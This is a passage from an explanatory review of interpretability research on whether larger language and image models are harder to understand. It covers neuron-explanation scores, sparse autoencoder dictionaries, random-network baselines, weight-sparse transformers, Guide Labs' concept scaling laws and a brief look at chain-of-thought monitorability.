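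Even a clear valley could have a cause other than confused concepts. Olah suggests that weaker models may have more superposition, or may have memorised details of small data sets. The comparison of ResNet50 with VGG16 supports his caution, because superposition in the neurons hid a difference between the networks that dictionary entries revealed. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to train one type of network at many sizes, from very small upwards, on the same data, and extract features from each in the same way.

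The curve may also be specific to images. Neel Nanda, who also studies the internals of networks, objects in the same discussion that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are hard to interpret. Another participant replies that people may understand nearly everything a tiny language model does, but it does very little. As models grow, people could therefore understand a smaller share of their abilities but more in total.

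## Automated measurements across language models of different sizes

It is hard to test on people whether they understand a smaller share of a language model as it grows, so researchers have mostly used other language models as judges. By these judges' scores, neurons are harder to explain in larger models, but some specially designed models become easier to interpret as they grow.

### How one model scores another

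OpenAI researchers set out the basic method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). In the terms that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) use in *Automated Interpretability*, the *subject model* is the one whose neurons need explaining, and the *explainer* is a second language model that describes them. The method has three steps:

1. The explainer sees some text, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
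2. A language model sees only this description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. The closer the match, the higher the score.

Suppose the description is "responds to films and entertainment", and the text is "The film opened in Paris". With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| | The | film | opened | in | Paris |
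|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Measured as a correlation, the match is 0.92. The description earns a high score even though the prediction for "Paris" is wrong.

Later versions often replace the exact activations with a yes-or-no question. SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses one of these versions, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) summarises. A judge writes a description from some examples, then decides which of *M* new passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct answers:

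score = (1/*M*) Σ 1[*ŷ*ₘ = *y*ₘ]

Here *y*ₘ is 1 if passage *m* activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, *ŷ*ₘ is the judge's answer, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If the judge is correct on 17 of 20 passages, the feature scores 0.85.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a version of this test to 100 random neurons per model. For each neuron, the judge sees ten passages that activate it and ten that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.667 for an ordinary language model and 0.866 for an equally wide model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once.

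The paper cites earlier work in which such scores agreed closely with people's assessments of neurons. But the ten activating passages favour strong activations, so the score is less informative about a neuron's weaker, more ordinary ones, as in the forced-choice task with images. A high score also doesn't show what the network does with the feature, or whether a reader of the description could predict the network's output.

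### From neurons to dictionary features

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* that the method worked less well on larger models. One possible reason is that neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

This result suggests that larger language models are harder to interpret, but a weak explainer can also cause low scores. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, average scores rose when the explainer was more capable, and when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanations. Even GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, so some of the decline with size may reflect the limits of a 2023 explainer. Scores also improved when the researchers trained subject models with different activation functions, so properties of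 the subject model other than size also affect scores.

Neurons may also be the wrong units to explain. If superposition makes a neuron respond to several unrelated things, no short description will fit it, however good the explainer is. Sparse autoencoders offer a different set of units, but in 2023 Anthropic's researchers had demonstrated them only on a one-layer language model. A major concern at the time was that the method might not work on models in commercial use.

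Low scores for a large model's neurons don't mean that the model has no readable features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of these responded to the same idea in several languages. Some responded both to examples of a thing and to discussion of it, such as code with a security flaw and text about security flaws.

The researchers also studied how dictionaries improve with the computing power used to train them. As computing power increased, the training loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They had no definitive measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the loss as a proxy. They had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain interpretable features.

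Larger dictionaries also had more "dead" entries, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many active ones. Some of the dead entries may just represent rare subjects, since a subject that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably not appear in the sample. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to leave fewer dead entries.

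These trends describe dictionaries of different sizes for a single model, whose size Anthropic has not published. They don't show whether a larger model would be easier or harder to interpret.

### High scores for untrained networks

A network can also get a high interpretability score without having learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, and over a wide range of model sizes, features from the random networks got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained ones. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

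A likely reason is that even a random network produces different activations for different words. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that activates whenever the text contains "violin", and a judge can then describe it as responding to that word. The description is accurate, but it only reflects a difference that was already in the text. Zimmermann and colleagues found something similar with colour in an untrained image network.

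Average scores for models of different sizes are hard to compare without also scoring an untrained model of each size. If a small and a large model both score 0.8, but untrained versions of both also score 0.8, the equal scores don't show that researchers understand the large model as well as the small one. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely making this comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares sparse autoencoders with random baselines.

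The objection applies most strongly to averages over many features. A feature that responds both to insecure code and to discussions of insecure code is harder to dismiss, because no single word would identify both. But an average score doesn't show how many features are like this.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

Developers can also train a network to have readable parts, instead of looking for better units in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

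The layers of a language model pass information to one another through a shared list of numbers, whose entries are called channels. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels or use more neurons for it than necessary.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. In one task, it has to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons or channels, and edges, which are the non-zero weights that connect them.

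The pruning program removes a node by freezing its activation at its average value. It learns which nodes to keep by minimising task errors and circuit size together. In most experiments, the circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The researchers then compared a sparse model with a dense one, an ordinary model with few or no zero weights. The two had about the same pretraining loss, so they were about equally good at predicting Python code in general. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged that performance.

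Part of the difference may come from how edges are counted. In a dense model, almost every pair of nodes that could be connected has a non-zero weight between them, however small. So a dense circuit in which ten nodes each feed into ten others has about 100 edges, even if only a few matter much.

The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to check by hand. At the opening mark, an early layer computes one value for whether the mark is a quotation mark and another for whether it is double or single. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The model then uses the copied value to predict the matching mark.

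Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, because the list may be inside another list. It averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough, rather than counting the open brackets exactly. Two open brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02.

From this description, the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a very long nested list for a simple one, and that stray open brackets in an earlier comment would make it treat a simple list as nested. Both predictions were correct, and the problem with long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a small number of edges.

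The readers were experts who spent about a day on each circuit. They studied only three tasks in this detail and chose them because the circuits looked simple. They also knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. The main components of the quotation circuit had 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit used 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit had about 1,500 such edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

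### Why a larger sparse model can be easier to read

Gao and colleagues found that the effect of size depends on which weights they counted. When they made more weights zero but kept the total number the same, circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. When they widened the model but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, circuits became smaller and the model predicted code better.

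The wider model has more places to put the same number of non-zero weights, so it can represent a greater variety of computations. If the number of possible places increases tenfold, training has about 3.3 more bits of choice for each non-zero weight. Each neuron also has fewer non-zero weights on average. For example, 10,000 non-zero weights average 10 per neuron across 1,000 neurons, but only 2.5 across 4,000. With more neurons, there is also less need to use one neuron for several purposes.

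The total number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much there is to interpret in these models, since zero weights contribute nothing. But this comparison kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, while an ordinary model gains them at the same rate as it gains parameters, so the result does not show that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow.

Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had not scaled them past tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Even the small models had some nodes with several unrelated functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

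Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside dense models, with learned translations between their activations, to study the dense models more directly. They changed a value in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, then translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. The method worked less well on a second task, and they describe these results as preliminary.

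Circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. More capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description, and even the smallest circuits for those would be too large to understand.

### Descriptions of individual weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a large text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write rules for recognising such places. A rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

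To score a rule, they measured how much of the damage it accounted for. Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If they put the weight back only where the rule applies, and the loss is then just 0.001 above normal, the *recovery* is 0.9. If they put it back only where the rule does *not* apply, and the loss is still 0.008 above normal, the *inverse* is 0.2. The rule's score is

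min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

which is 0.8 in this example. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without this limit, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

The researchers tested one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, two models with the same architecture trained on simple stories (one sparse and one dense), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. For each of three versions of the test, the table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The strictest version required a reliably high average over ten samples of new text.

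| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the cleanest comparison, because they share an architecture. On the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times as many interpretable weights. For Pythia-70m, the share fell from 12.0% on the original text to 0.4%, which shows how easily a judge can find a pattern that doesn't hold up elsewhere. (The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

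Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them hardly affect the predictions, so failing to explain them may not matter much. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed. A rule also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Guide Labs' scaling laws

The company Guide Labs builds interpretability into language models by giving them a vocabulary of named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design and its largest example, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. A *concept module* near the end of the network replaces the activations for each token with a sum of three parts:

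**h̄** = **k̂** + **û** + **ε**

The first part, **k̂**, combines the directions of known, named concepts. The second, **û**, combines unnamed concepts that the model discovered during training. The last, **ε**, is the remainder. The model's final step is a weighted sum, so the score it gives to each possible next word splits exactly into contributions from these parts. For example, "mortgage" might get 6 points, of which 4 come from known concepts such as home loans, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the remainder.

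The known concepts come from a fixed library of 33,732 labels. To build it, the researchers had a language model tag millions of documents, then merged the tags into concepts. Another program marked which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text.

Nine annotators tested a small part of the library. They saw lists of words unusually common in passages with a given label, but did not see the label. In their 303 responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated how well several names fitted the words. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.08 to 2.72. This is decent evidence that most of the labels in the sample made sense. But the word lists came from the training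 text, so the study did not test whether people understood the model.

**The four metrics.** The researchers trained families of models over a thousandfold range of computation and measured four properties:

- *Concept loss* is the error in predicting which known concepts appear in a passage.
- *Concept independence loss* measures how far the known and discovered parts carry overlapping information.
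- *Concept contribution* is the share of a prediction that comes from known and discovered concepts rather than the remainder. In the "mortgage" example, it is 5.5/6, or 92%.
- *Known concept alignment* measures whether a concept's direction favours words that fit its label, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5.

Lower is better for the two losses, and higher is better for the other two. All four improved with computation. To separate the effects of model size and data, the researchers fitted this law to each metric:

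*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*ₚ/*P*^α + *A*_D/*D*^β)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *e* is the value that the metric approaches as both grow. The exponents α and β set how quickly the remaining gap shrinks as each grows. The sign is plus for the two losses and minus for the other two metrics. This law explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for a law that used only total computation.

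Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the result as more parameters giving better separation of concepts and more data giving better agreement with human labels. For a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so no single choice is best for every metric. The researchers also used both laws to predict Steerling-8B from the smaller models:

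| Metric | Improves mainly with | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | Parameters | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Both | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Tokens | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the predictions were close under either law. The model did better on independence than the simpler law predicted, but much worse than the more detailed law predicted. Guide Labs reports only the favourable comparison in its summary. The detailed law fitted the small models better, so its failed prediction weakens the claim that larger models reliably separate concepts more cleanly.

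Steerling-8B did not follow the trends smoothly during training either. Alignment peaked in the first third of the main training run and then fell, although the model kept seeing more data. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third, to about 2.7, which is worse than either prediction. Madsen and colleagues attribute this rise to their training schedules. They then changed the schedules and the independence penalty and trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens. The measured values in the table were taken after this stage. The laws may therefore hold only for a particular way of training.

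### What the company's metrics leave out

Guide Labs designed the metrics it used to measure its own interface. Training directly penalised the two losses and pushed the model to use its concepts rather than the remainder, so alignment was the only metric that wasn't a direct target. The metrics also only work on models with a concept module, so they can't show whether Steerling-8B is easier to interpret than an ordinary model.

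Some of the metrics can also look good when a reader would learn little. Concept contribution includes the discovered concepts, which have no names. In the "mortgage" example, it would still be 92% if all 5.5 points came from discovered concepts. The concept loss is small partly because any given passage has very few of the labels. If a passage has ten of the 33,732 labels, a model that gave every label the same low probability would have a loss of about 0.0027, not far above Steerling-8B's 0.002.

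Most importantly, none of the four metrics measures whether a person can predict what the model will do. Madsen and colleagues could have shown people the concepts behind some predictions and asked them how the output would change without one of those concepts. The module makes this test unusually easy to set up, because it can calculate each concept's direct contribution exactly. But it makes only the end of the network interpretable, and the layers that determine which concepts are active are still an ordinary neural network.

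The design seems to reduce capability only slightly. Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the researchers kept the remainder **ε** because removing it made the model noticeably less capable, so its concepts evidently did not capture everything it needs.

### Whether superposition worsens with size

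Guide Labs presents its results as contrary to an expectation that larger models are harder to interpret because they pack more features into the same space. In line with that expectation, *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

Larger models usually have more dimensions as well as more features, so crowding gets worse only if features grow in number faster than dimensions do. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the two grew at the same rate when there were far more features than dimensions. The 2023 neuron scores fit the expectation that superposition gets worse in larger models, though weak explainers could also account for them. The ordinary models in *Sparse Transformer* point slightly the other way, since their average scores rose from 0.565 to 0.605 and then 0.667 as the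 models became wider.

The Guide Labs study can't settle the question, because it used the same library for every model. Larger models are expected to learn more features, but the study measured how well models of different sizes handle a fixed set, which should get easier as the model grows. In the smallest models, with about 10 million parameters, the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters, leaving very little capacity for anything else.

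The concept module does not remove superposition either. Steerling-8B has about 101,000 discovered concepts besides the known ones, for a total of nearly 135,000 directions, far more than its activations have dimensions. The design builds all the discovered directions from 256 shared ones to save parameters. The module does record each direction, so researchers don't have to search for it afterwards.

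As with image networks, a proper test would need one type of ordinary model at many sizes, along with an untrained network of each size. People would then use the extracted features to predict what each model would do. If superposition makes larger models harder to interpret, these predictions should get worse with size even when the dictionaries grow along with the models.

### Written reasoning

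Many language models now write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, so readers can interpret these steps without looking inside the network. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score this text for *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers checked that the scores responded to deliberately damaged reasoning, then found that several leading models scored well on difficult problems. These results don't establish how readability changes with model size or with how much reasoning a model does before answering. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) addresses size and concludes that larger models depend more on their written steps. That would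 make the steps a better guide to a larger model's answer, but only for readers who can understand them.
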